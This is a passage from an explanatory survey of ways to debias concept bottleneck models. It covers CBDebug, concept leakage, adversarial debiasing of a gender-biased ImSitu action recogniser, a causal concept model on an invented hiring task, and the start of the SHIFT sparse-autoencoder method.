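| CBDebug | 68.7 ± 4.1 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Reweighting alone did at least as well for the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points, so altering the images didn't help here. Some loss of average accuracy is expected when gender helps predict hair colour in the test photographs, because a model that has to recognise blond men will also label some men blond who aren't. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets and describes a similar general trade-off, in which better worst-group accuracy comes with lower precision for the worst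 class.

Average accuracy after simple removal was 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Most people in the photographs have dark hair, so the edited model must have labeled most of them blond. This is the threshold problem again, and a developer who checked only that the concepts "male face" and "female face" were gone would have missed it.

CBDebug's top five concepts for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". Neither "granite" nor "house" is evidence that someone has dark hair, so the repaired model seems to have replaced the named gender concepts partly with other spurious correlations in the data.

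The last test used ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which rulers, ink marks and similar artefacts correlate with the diagnosis. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The unedited model scored 39.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, which can happen when a shortcut learned in training points to the wrong diagnosis in the test data. CBDebug reached 58.0 ± 11.6%, still too close to chance for medical use.

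### Shortcuts that affect only some classes

CBDebug treats a marked concept as spurious for the whole task. That suits Waterbirds, where the background is never a reason for the label, but not a classifier with many classes, where "snow" may be good evidence for "winter" and poor evidence for "wolf". Deleting "snow" everywhere to fix "wolf" would make the classifier worse at recognizing "winter". Enouen and Galhotra list this among the limitations of their method. The older techniques are more flexible, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues prune a concept from one class at a time and ProtoPDebug lets the user forbid a patch for a single class.

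### Methods that need no concept feedback

Some training methods try to find the misleading examples automatically. *Just Train Twice* trains a model briefly, then trains again with more weight on the images the model got wrong. *Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the images on which the biased model does poorly. Both methods assume that a model learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes are mostly on images where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land.

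Enouen and Galhotra tried Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure with PIP-Net. Just Train Twice made no real difference, with a worst-group accuracy of 71.7 ± 2.6% on Waterbirds and 51.9 ± 1.6% on MetaShift. Learning from Failure reached 75.4 ± 0.8% and 56.0 ± 1.4%, about a percentage point higher on each dataset than deleting concepts by hand. CBDebug did best, with 79.4 ± 4.3% and 57.3 ± 3.1%, but its lead on MetaShift is well within the ± ranges.

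The comparison may also understate how well the automatic methods work. To avoid using group labels, Enouen and Galhotra chose the settings for both by average accuracy, which is a poor guide here. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class* works surprisingly well and needs no group labels either. Someone who only wants a more robust bird classifier might get most of the benefit without asking anyone about concepts. But concept feedback gives the user a say in what counts as a shortcut, which an automatic method has to infer from the model's mistakes. Some images are hard to classify for reasons other than a shortcut, and an ornithologist who knows that the classifier will only be used on photos of birds on lakes may prefer to leave "lake" in.

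## Removing gendered concepts from an action recogniser

Gender is harder to remove from an image classifier than scenery, because clothes, objects and activities all give some information about it. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tried to remove gender from a CBM that recognises what people in photographs are doing. They passed fewer concept scores to the last layer, trained the CBM against a second model that guesses gender, and deleted gendered concepts, which helped least.

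### The photographs and the concepts

The photographs come from ImSitu, a dataset that labels each picture with an action, such as frying or pedalling, and with whoever is performing it. Tong and colleagues used the 200 most common actions and kept only pictures whose labels include "man", "woman" or a similar word, such as "boy" or "bride". That left 20,792 pictures, 51.9% of them showing men. The gender split is less even within individual actions, so always guessing the more common gender for each action would be right 61.54% of the time.

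The researchers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate the concepts. For each action, they asked it for the most important features, the things people commonly see around the action, and a broader category. They dropped long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the name of an action, which left 1,976 concepts. Most are objects or places, such as "kettle", "soccer ball" and "beach". They then dropped concepts that matched none of the pictures well. CLIP scored each picture for each remaining concept, and a sparse linear layer predicted the action from those scores. Researchers call this design a *label-free* CBM because nobody has to label the concepts by hand.

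### How to compute bias amplification

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced this measure of bias amplification in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They call a model that guesses gender an *attacker*. One attacker guesses from the recogniser's predictions, and another from noisy labels that are as accurate as those predictions. The measure is the first attacker's accuracy minus the second's.

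Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are frying, and the rest are driving. An attacker who sees the true labels should guess "woman" for frying and "man" for driving, and will be right 60% of the time. The table adds two models that each get 80% of the actions right. One makes random errors, while the other makes only stereotyped ones, labelling 20 of the women who are driving as frying and 20 of the men who are frying as driving.

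| | Women labelled "frying" | Men labelled "frying" | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Model with random errors | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Model with stereotyped errors | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The second model has a bias amplification of 80 − 56 = 24 percentage points. Comparing it with the true labels would give only 20 points, because that does not account for random errors, which weaken the measured link between gender and action.

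On ImSitu, Wang and colleagues' attacker guessed gender correctly 76.93% of the time from an ordinary network's outputs and 56.46% of the time from equally accurate noisy labels, an amplification of 20.47 points. Tong and colleagues report less than half that amplification for all their models, but their models aren't necessarily less biased. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the network's numerical score for every action, while the noisy labels had no scores. A full set of scores holds more information than a label, which probably accounts for some of the 20 points. Tong and colleagues describe using the model's predicted labels instead, which makes the two accuracies more comparable.

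### What the bottleneck failed to hide

Tong and colleagues first compared the CBM with a dense linear layer trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. The dense classifier got 44.10% of the actions right and amplified bias by 8.68 points. The CBM got 41.51% right and amplified bias by 8.19 points. Predicting actions from concepts therefore reduced amplification by about half a point and accuracy by 2.6 points. CLIP with no further training, choosing the action whose name best matched the picture, got 30.74% right and amplified bias by 7.12 points, which suggests that much of the bias was already in CLIP.

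For one picture of frying, 332 concepts still made a non-zero contribution (score times weight). The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", but the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest contributions for each action, the model changed its answer to "cooking". The top of the list would therefore look like a convincing explanation, even though it was not enough to produce the original prediction.

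The small contributions in the example could carry a lot of information about gender, but the example doesn't show that they do. Other experiments show that gender cues are spread widely through a photograph. When Wang and colleagues blacked out people's faces in ImSitu and retrained their network, its amplification fell only from 20.47 to 19.78 points. Blacking out the whole box around each person lowered it to 10.08, but also lowered the F1 score from 40.11 to 22.75.

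Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a small network to guess gender using only the objects that a detector had found in a picture. In four collections, each sampled to have equal numbers of men and women, it was right between 71% and 81% of the time. Everyday objects are therefore proxies for gender, and a bottleneck made of them will pass on information about gender even if every concept score is perfectly accurate.

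### Why concept scores carry more than their names

The scores in a label-free CBM are not perfectly accurate, and concept leakage (information in a score beyond what the concept's name covers) adds to the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed leakage early on with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained one network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on pictures that included no fours or fives, then trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true answer to both concepts is "no" for every picture, which doesn't help separate odd from even, but the second network was right 69% of the time. It could do this because a digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher score for "is a 4", so the score depends on the digit's general shape.

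Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, made by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and recording which side each picture fell on. With one such concept, the second network told odd from even with 55.8% accuracy using the yes-or-no answers and 59.2% using the scores. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78.3% and 92.4%. Longer lists therefore carry more information in both forms, and the advantage of the scores grows with the length of the list.

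Leakage can get much worse when the concept scores and the label predictor are trained together. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't separate cats from dogs. A jointly trained model can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, so the last layer can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. In an extreme case, with little weight on concept accuracy, their model got all of a bird's concepts right in 0.1% of photographs but identified the species correctly in 82.1%.

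Joint training can't explain the ImSitu results, because CLIP's scores were fixed before the last layer started to learn. The explanation there is mostly linear algebra. This version of CLIP represents a picture as a vector z of 512 numbers. If the rows of a matrix T are the vectors for the concepts' text, the concept scores are

s = Tz.

When T has 512 linearly independent rows, one can solve this equation for z. The scores then contain everything CLIP encoded about the picture, including clues to gender. This also explains why, as Shi and colleagues point out, a long enough concept list lets a linear layer rebuild the original classifier. For any linear classifier V on the image vectors, one can choose concept weights W so that WT = V. The ImSitu list is long enough for this, since one of the models used an average of 804 concepts per action. The penalty on large weights discourages many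 choices of W, which is presumably why the CBM was slightly less accurate and slightly less biased than the dense classifier.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shows that a model can classify just as well when its concept names are wrong. The standard label-free CBM trains a layer to reproduce CLIP's concept scores. Park shuffled those scores among the training pictures, so that a trout might get the scores of a tractor, and then trained the model as usual. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.8% with the correct scores. A CBM with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1%, the level of chance. Park had to switch off the filter that drops poorly matched concepts, because it would have rejected all of them, so a developer would notice a failure this extreme, but not from the classifier's accuracy.

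Leakage explains why predicting through concepts removed so little of the gender bias, but it did not cause the bias. Among the ImSitu baselines, the dense classifier amplified bias the most, even though it has no concepts to leak through. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, but the ImSitu result supports Espinosa Zarlenga's warning that treating the two as the same problem obscures where shortcuts come from.

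### Passing on fewer or coarser scores

If hundreds of faint matches carry the hidden information, an obvious remedy is to drop them. For each picture, Tong and colleagues' *top-k filter* keeps the k highest concept scores and sets the others to zero before they reach the last layer. The resulting CBM classified 43.35% of actions correctly with an amplification of 7.84 points, making it more accurate than the sparse CBM, with less amplification. The filter also needs no gender labels.

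The filter was especially useful with few concepts. Keeping 30 scores per picture gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with about 12% for a sparse CBM with an average of 31 concepts per action. This comparison somewhat favours the filter, because it can select a different 30 concepts from the whole list for each picture, while the sparse model uses the same 31 or so for an action in every picture. A person checking the filtered model would therefore have many more weights to read.

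Accuracy rose with k and approached the dense classifier's when k was 1,000. The model with 43.35% accuracy therefore probably kept hundreds of scores per picture, which could easily still encode gender. Tong and colleagues also tried rounding the remaining scores in steps of half a standard deviation. This reduced bias slightly when k was large but made no significant difference when k was small.

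Rounding every score to yes or no is the most drastic version. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc information bottleneck, an improvised way to keep what a score tells us about its concept and compress the rest. Rounding usually lowers accuracy. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiment, the CBM with yes-or-no concepts identified species with 79.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for the best model with continuous scores. They raised the former to 81.7% by predicting the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, so that the model could learn, for example, that fur rules out scales.

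Park's own model reaches a similar result by treating each picture as a mixture of typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. With CLIP as the image encoder, it reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the leaky label-free CBM, and its accuracy stayed at chance when Park shuffled the concept labels. So using yes-or-no concepts may not have to reduce accuracy, at least on that dataset.

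ImSitu would be harder because it has no true concept labels, so someone would have to choose a cut-off for each concept's CLIP score. Tong and colleagues note that these scores mostly lie between about 0.1 and 0.25, which leaves no clear gap for a cut-off. Yes-or-no answers also wouldn't deal with proxies, since a correct "yes" for "necktie" is still a strong clue to gender.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reduces leakage by restricting which concepts can influence which labels. A developer could let "stove" count towards "frying" but block "necktie". This seems promising for gender because it would also block the many faint, irrelevant matches. The drawback is that 200 actions and 1,976 concepts give about 395,000 possible links to judge.

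These remedies are hard to compare on real photographs because nobody knows how well a perfect set of concept labels would predict the action. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by using computer-generated pictures of robots. They choose the rule that connects body parts to labels, so they know how accurate a model could be without leakage. This helps to test a design, but checking whether it removes gender from photographs still requires an attacker like Wang and colleagues'.

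### Deleting the gendered concepts

To decide what to delete, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of CBM to predict gender instead of the action and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some of the top ten for each gender were clothes or accessories, such as "necktie" and "tie rack" for men and "blouse" for women. Others were occupations, with "surgeon" on the men's list and "nurse", "midwife" and "therapist" on the women's. But "clay" and "mat" also counted towards "man", and "goal" and "mixer" towards "woman".

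Removing the clothing concepts is easy to justify, since a necktie is rarely good evidence that someone is frying or driving. Removing "nurse" and "football" is harder to justify, because they may be good evidence for particular actions. Without them, the model would recognise those actions less accurately, for men as well as women.

"Clay" could be on the list for several reasons. Perhaps more of the photographs with clay happen to show men, or perhaps CLIP's score for "clay" responds to something else about the men in the pictures. A large weight can also be misleading in itself. Imagine that the score for "apron" goes up by one when the person is a woman and by one when there is clay in the picture. The best way to find the women is then

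apron − clay,

which gives "clay" a large weight towards "man" even if men and women are equally likely to be handling it. Deleting "clay" would make gender harder to read from "apron", but deleting "apron" would remove the actual source. Some of the words are ambiguous too. "Chuck" and "dolly" were near the top of the men's and women's lists. GPT-3 may have meant pieces of equipment, but CLIP learned from captions, in which Chuck and Dolly can also be people.

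A simpler option is to judge the concepts by their names. Tong and colleagues asked the language model to rate how gendered each concept was and removed the 46 with the highest ratings. This needs neither gender labels nor another classifier, but it will miss any concept whose name sounds neutral but whose score contains information about gender.

Removing the concepts and retraining the CBM did not reduce bias. Tong and colleagues were surprised, and suggest that the new weights leaked gender through the remaining concepts. That explanation is very plausible given s = Tz. T almost certainly still has 512 independent rows after losing 46, so the last layer can reproduce nearly any classifier it could have learned before. Ordinary retraining had the same effect on Waterbirds, where other background concepts replaced the deleted ones.

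Tong and colleagues then kept the original weights and set the deleted concepts to zero at test time. Removing the gender predictor's top 50 concepts cut amplification by 0.5 points, and removing the language model's list of 46 cut it by 0.3. Either edit lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. Both reductions in amplification are small for a measure that relies on random changes to the labels. They averaged five runs but give no margin of error, so the difference between the two lists may be noise.

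### Training against a model that guesses gender

*Adversarial debiasing* doesn't require anyone to choose concepts. While the CBM learns to recognise actions, a second model, the adversary, learns to guess gender from the CBM's output. The CBM's training minimises

action loss − λ × adversary's loss,

so it benefits from recognising the action and from making the adversary wrong. A larger λ gives more importance to hiding gender. Both models keep updating, because an adversary that stopped learning would be easy to fool. In Tong and colleagues' version, this changes only the weights from concepts to actions, and CLIP's concept scores remain as they were.

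| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense classifier | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| Dense classifier, adversarial training | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| Sparse CBM, adversarial training | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| Top-k CBM | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| Top-k CBM, adversarial training | 42.69 | 6.29 |

Adversarial training lowered amplification by 1.3 to 1.6 points in all three models. Tong and colleagues' headline figure is a 28% reduction, from 8.68 points for the dense classifier to 6.29 for the top-k CBM with adversarial training. About a third of this reduction comes from switching to the top-k CBM. The fairest test of what the concepts add is to compare the dense classifier and the top-k CBM when both are adversarially trained, because their accuracy is then almost equal. In that comparison, the top-k CBM has 0.9 points less amplification.

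Tong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training offers a better trade-off than deleting concepts. This is clear for the top-k CBM, which lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. For the sparse CBM, adversarial training reduced amplification by 1.32 points and accuracy by 1.45 points, roughly the same ratio as deleting the gender predictor's top 50 concepts. Its advantage there is mainly that it removed more bias in total.

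Wang and colleagues had achieved much larger reductions with an adversary that took one of the network's internal layers as input. On ImSitu, amplification fell from 20.47 to 6.63 points, and the F1 score from 40.11 to 37.85. The two papers' measurements differ too much for a direct comparison, but the earlier method is probably more effective because it retrained the whole network, which could stop computing features that reveal gender. Tong and colleagues could only reweight a fixed set of scores. Wang and colleagues also found that balancing the data did not reduce amplification. With equal numbers of men and women for every action, it was 21.63 points, slightly higher than with the original data. They think the network was using things that nobody had labelled or balanced, such as children in the background of cooking scenes.

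The adversary and the bias measure are similar, since both involve a model guessing gender from predictions. A low score after adversarial training therefore shows only that one kind of attacker does badly, and a better one might still succeed. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat their attackers' accuracy as a lower bound, although their results changed by only about two points when they varied the attacker's design. Bias scores can also depend on what else is in the photographs. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out 10% of the objects in their test pictures, the bias score of one CLIP model, on a different measure, changed by an average of 16.6%.

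Adversarial training on a CBM lets a developer see which concepts changed. For "frying", concepts closely tied to the action contributed more after training, while concepts that would also fit other actions, such as "a kitchen timer", contributed less. Tong and colleagues suggest that this makes the model less likely to confuse frying with cooking in a way that depends on gender. However, some of the largest changes in weight were for concepts unrelated to frying. The list of changes therefore only partly explains how the bias fell, for the same reason that the stove and the oven only partly explained the original prediction.

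Adversarial training also needs a gender label for every training picture, and it targets only the labelled attribute. Tong and colleagues hope that the top-k filter will reduce other biases too, since it limits all hidden information. They could not check this for race or age, because ImSitu has no labels for either.

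## Blocking an unfair path in a hiring model built on a causal graph

Deleting gendered concepts barely reduced the bias on ImSitu, probably because hundreds of other concepts also fed into the prediction. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) propose a design with fewer routes to the prediction. They arrange the concepts in a causal graph, so that changing one concept affects the decision only along the graph's arrows, and fixing a concept along a path blocks the effect through that path. They tested this on an invented hiring task with a bias towards attractive people.

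### Concepts predicted side by side

An ordinary CBM predicts each concept from the image and connects all of them directly to the label. With three concepts, a hiring model might compute

score = w₁ × attractive + w₂ × qualified + w₃ × nose + b.

Suppose attractive people are more likely to count as qualified. Setting "qualified" to the same value for everyone removes that advantage, but w₁ × attractive is still in the sum, as are any proxies for looks, such as "heavy makeup".

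Changing "attractive" has the opposite problem, because the "qualified" score stays the same even if the manager would have judged the person differently. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) gives a medical example. Learning that a patient smokes should raise the estimated probability of lung cancer, but correcting "smoker" in a typical CBM changes no other concept.

### Direct effects, mediated effects and correlation

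A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A *mediator* is a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. For example, if attractiveness affects the "qualified" rating and that rating affects the hiring decision, "qualified" is a mediator.

Imagine a firm that hires people with probability

0.2 + 0.1 × attractive + 0.4 × qualified + 0.2 × young.

Managers rate 80% of attractive applicants as qualified, but only 30% of the others, purely because of their looks. Also, 70% of the attractive applicants are young, compared with 40% of the others. The firm therefore hires attractive applicants 36 percentage points more often, for three reasons:

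- The *direct effect* is 10 points, which comes from the weight on attractiveness itself. Deleting that weight removes it.
- The *mediated effect* is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, which comes from the biased ratings. Someone has to decide whether the rating is a fair reason to hire, and then fix it, correct it or leave it alone.
- The remaining 0.2 × 30 = 6 points are a correlation. Youth affects both attractiveness and hiring, but changing someone's looks would not make them younger. Editing "attractive" or "qualified" leaves this part in place, so the firm has to decide whether age should count at all.

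Deleting the weight on attractiveness would leave a gap of 26 points, and fixing the rating instead would leave 16, assuming nobody refits the model afterwards.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division between direct and mediated effects. When there are several mediators, it splits the mediated effect into one part for each, plus a term for interactions.

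Mathematics can't determine whether a mediated effect is unfair. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that some people will consider the mediator itself biased if they attribute group differences to outside causes. For example, a lower test score might reflect worse schooling, and people disagree about whether an employer should compensate for that. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that leaving the model unchanged is also a choice.

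### How the causal model computes a concept

De Felice and colleagues' model first turns the image into a separate vector for each concept. It predicts concepts with no incoming arrows directly from their vectors. It computes every other concept from its *parents*, the concepts with arrows pointing to it. For the hiring decision, this gives

hire = σ(θ₁ × qualified + θ₂ × nose),

where σ turns the sum into a probability. "Attractive" does not appear because its only path to the decision goes through "qualified".

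A small network called a *hypernetwork* predicts the weights θ₁ and θ₂ from the image's vector for "hire", so two applicants can have different weights. This lets the model fit complicated relationships while keeping a simple sum for each applicant.

The graph did not make the model less accurate on an ordinary CelebA task, predicting whether someone's mouth is slightly open. The model's average accuracy over the label and the concepts was 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for a linear CBM.

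### The hiring test

The fairness test also uses CelebA's celebrity photographs, with two labels that De Felice and colleagues added. They imagined casting a role that requires a pointy nose, with a hiring manager who prefers people who are attractive or heavily made up. The rules were

Qualified = (Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick) or Attractive,

Should be Hired = Qualified and Pointy Nose.

They measured the bias with the *causal concept effect*, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define as

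E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)].

Here f is the classifier's output, E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept C rather than selecting images that already have it. An effect of 25% means switching "Attractive" from 0 to 1 raises the average hiring output by 25 percentage points.

De Felice and colleagues measured this effect before and after fixing "Qualified". The table gives the results in percentage points. The stochastic CBM figures come from a later version of the paper than the others.

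| Model | Before | After fixing "Qualified" |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with a linear last layer | 12.3 ± 1.1 | 21.9 ± 1.3 |
| CBM with a small neural network as its last layer | 12.5 ± 3.1 | 11.8 ± 6.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 19.0 ± 3.6 | 8.2 ± 2.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| Causally reliable CBM | 25.1 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The stochastic CBM models correlations between concepts, so setting one can also shift the others. Both still had a substantial effect after the edit, and only the causal model's effect fell to zero.

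The "before" column measures different effects in different models, so it doesn't rank them by bias. In the two ordinary CBMs, "Qualified" does not respond to a change in "Attractive", so the measure captures only the direct effect. The causal model's 25.1 points are entirely mediated. Under the rules above, the true direct effect is zero, and the true total effect is the share of people who have a pointy nose but don't wear both heavy makeup and lipstick, assuming attractiveness doesn't affect any of those attributes.

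The ordinary CBMs used "Attractive" directly even though the hiring rule doesn't mention it, probably because they had to estimate "Qualified" from a photograph. When that estimate is uncertain, "Attractive" provides extra information about the true value, so the last layer gives it some weight. Noise in the estimate of a mediator can therefore make a mediated effect look partly direct.

The linear CBM's effect probably rose because of the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose "Attractive" adds 1 to the score. For someone with a score of −3, that raises the probability from 5% to 12%. If fixing "Qualified" adds 3 to everyone's score, the same person starts at 0, and "Attractive" raises the probability from 50% to 73%. "Attractive" now changes many more decisions, even though its weight is the same.

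### Why the causal model had to reach zero

Once "Qualified" is fixed, the causal model's formula for "hire" does not depend on the "Attractive" score, so even an untrained model with this graph would get exactly 0.0%. The result confirms that the edit works as designed, but it is not evidence that the model has stopped using attractiveness.

Attractiveness could also affect hiring through the photograph. The hypernetwork predicts θ₁ and θ₂ from the image, so it could give attractive faces larger weights. Those applicants would then get higher hiring scores even with "Qualified" set to 1 for everyone. Switching the "Attractive" concept would not reveal this, because the photograph, and therefore the weights, would stay the same. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function of the image, whatever the graph looks like. They present this as a strength because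 the graph need not limit accuracy, but it also means the graph does not limit what information the model can use from a face.

This is a form of concept leakage, and another experiment in the same paper gives reason to worry about it. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the digits' colours predicted the answer in training but not in the test. The pipeline correctly removed the arrow from colour to the answer, but the causal model still got only 50% of the test digits right, no better than the ordinary CBMs, because the networks that read the images had not learned to handle the new colours. When the researchers supplied the correct number for each digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors had come from misreading the numbers, not from the step from number to answer.

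Goyal and colleagues' original definition is more demanding. It requires changing the concept in the process that generates the images, so that everything in the picture that depends on it changes too. For the hiring model, that would mean comparing realistic versions of the same face that differ in attractiveness. An easier check would be to fix "Qualified" and see whether attractive people still get higher scores than others with the same nose. Such a gap could come from a correlation with something else, but it would show that the edit hadn't made the outcomes equal.

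### When the graph is wrong

De Felice and colleagues wrote the rules for the hiring task, so they knew which path was unfair, but usually someone has to find it. Their automated pipeline first uses a standard algorithm to search for a graph that fits the data. Data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points, so a language model then resolves the unclear cases using retrieved documents.

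The researchers tested the pipeline on synthetic datasets with known graphs. It made 1 mistake on a lung-disease network with 8 true arrows, 7 on a protein network with 17, and 22 on a weather network with 66. The flat graph of an ordinary CBM would have had 11, 23 and 117 mistakes. Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o reduced the mistakes on the protein network to about 3, but did not help on the weather network.

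A missing arrow is particularly dangerous for fairness. Suppose a manager favours attractive people when rating them and again when making the final choice, but the graph includes only the first effect. Fixing "Qualified" would still give a causal concept effect of 0.0%, even though the model could learn the second effect through its image-dependent weights. When scoring graph errors, De Felice and colleagues count a missing arrow as only a quarter as bad as an invented one, reasoning that removing arrows is more conservative. That is reasonable if the worry is spurious correlations, but for someone looking for hidden discrimination, a missing arrow is worse than an invented one.

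Accuracy won't reveal the mistake either. When the researchers randomly flipped, added or removed arrows, the models predicted about as well as before. On a patient-monitoring dataset, accuracy was 61.9% with 5% of the arrows altered and 61.4% with all of them altered. The researchers call this robustness, and it is useful for prediction, but it also means a model can predict well with a graph that is useless for deciding what to block.

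In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues let the model learn the graph's arrows during training and tested whether they could make two facial attributes causally independent. De Felice and colleagues object that such a graph captures associations in the data, which may not be causal. A graph can accurately show that a model uses colour to decide whether a digit is odd, even though colour doesn't determine whether a digit is odd.

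### What else the mediator contains

Holding "Qualified" constant discarded no useful information in the CelebA test, because the concept reflected only the manager's preferences about looks and makeup. A real rating would probably also reflect skill.

Suppose the manager counts people as qualified if they can act or are attractive. If "Qualified" were fixed at 1, the casting director would hire everyone with a pointy nose, including those who can't act. If it were fixed at 0, the director would hire nobody. Both values remove the effect of attractiveness, but they also keep the director from selecting for acting ability.

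A better edit would set "Attractive" to 0 for everyone and recompute "Qualified" from its parents. If the graph includes "can act", only people who can act would still count as qualified. An ordinary CBM can't recompute "Qualified" this way because it predicts it directly from the photograph, and that prediction already includes the manager's bias. The causal model would do better in principle, but its weights for "Qualified" also come from the image and could bring back some of the bias.

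In the CelebA task, this narrower edit would remove the preference for attractiveness but leave the one for heavy makeup and lipstick. De Felice and colleagues wanted to remove both, so fixing the mediator suited their purpose.

### An earlier method for hidden causes

A causal graph of named concepts can also miss a variable that nobody recorded. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addressed the case where a hidden variable affects both the image and the concept labels. For example, lighting might change both how a bird looks in a photograph and which colour an annotator picks for its wings.

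This method replaces each concept label c with E[c | y], its average among examples with the same class label y. It then trains one network to predict these averages from the images and another to predict the class from the concepts. If the hidden variable is unrelated to y, its influence averages out. On synthetic data, this recovered the true concepts better than ordinary training, whose error did not disappear even with more data. Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each bird species is a rougher version of the same idea.

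The hidden variable must be unrelated to the label, and most of the biases that matter here don't meet that condition. In the Waterbirds training set, the average of a "water background" concept would be 0.95 for waterbirds and 0.05 for landbirds. Using those averages would make the concept an almost perfect stand-in for the label instead of removing it. The same would happen with gender if past employers had mostly hired men.

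### Tests on real data

Researchers have tested several related models on real images, but mainly for accuracy. On chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, De Felice and colleagues' model averaged 74.7% accuracy over label and concepts, compared with 74.0% for a linear CBM. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrections to bird and X-ray concepts help more when they also update neighbouring concepts, but the links between concepts needn't be causal. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* also lets corrections spread through a graph and explicitly makes no causal assumptions.

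Chen and Zhao come closer to a test of bias. Their model combines a neural network's concept predictions with a second model that uses a causal graph to calculate how correcting one concept should affect the others. After corrections, it was more accurate than five alternatives on five benchmarks. Its advantage was small on familiar data but large when the test images differed from the training images, and one of those tests changed a spurious correlation. The method assumes that someone already knows the graph and that no hidden variable affects several concepts at once. These assumptions would be hard to justify for hiring.

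Rountree and colleagues build causal effects into training instead. They penalise a model if an absent concept can change its output, if the concepts that are present don't add up to the right answer, or if concepts interact rather than contribute separately. They tested this on bird photographs, simulated driving and simulated aircraft control. They state that these are effects of the model's concepts on its output, and don't show how changing the input would affect that output. The same limit applies to the 0.0% in the hiring test.

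With real applicants, nobody can look up the true causal graph behind an employer's decisions. A tester can still swap the names on applications and measure the gap in outcomes, as researchers have done with language models that screen job applicants.

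## Deleting gender features from an occupation classifier

De Felice and colleagues could block an unfair path only because they had named the concepts and drawn the arrows themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in a network after training, so a developer can then look for the unfair ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on a classifier that had learned to guess people's occupations from their gender. Their method, SHIFT, nearly eliminated the bias without gender labels, although the test was probably too easy.

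### Male professors and female nurses

The test uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues kept only the biographies of professors and nurses. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It averages the model's activations over all the tokens in a biography and predicts "professor" or "nurse" from the result. In the training set, the word "she" predicts the label as well as "hospital" does. Unlike Waterbirds, this training set has no mismatched examples, such as male nurses, for a method like CBDebug to reweight.

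The classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. On the test set, it got the occupation right 61.9% of the time, but it got the gender right 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman".

### How SHIFT works

SHIFT (short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) starts by finding the features that matter to the classifier. Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs at many points in Pythia-70M, which gave them about half a million features to consider. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss L when its strength f drops to zero:

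effect = L(0) − L(f).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. SHIFT instead estimates it from the slope of the loss,

effect ≈ −f × ∂L/∂f,

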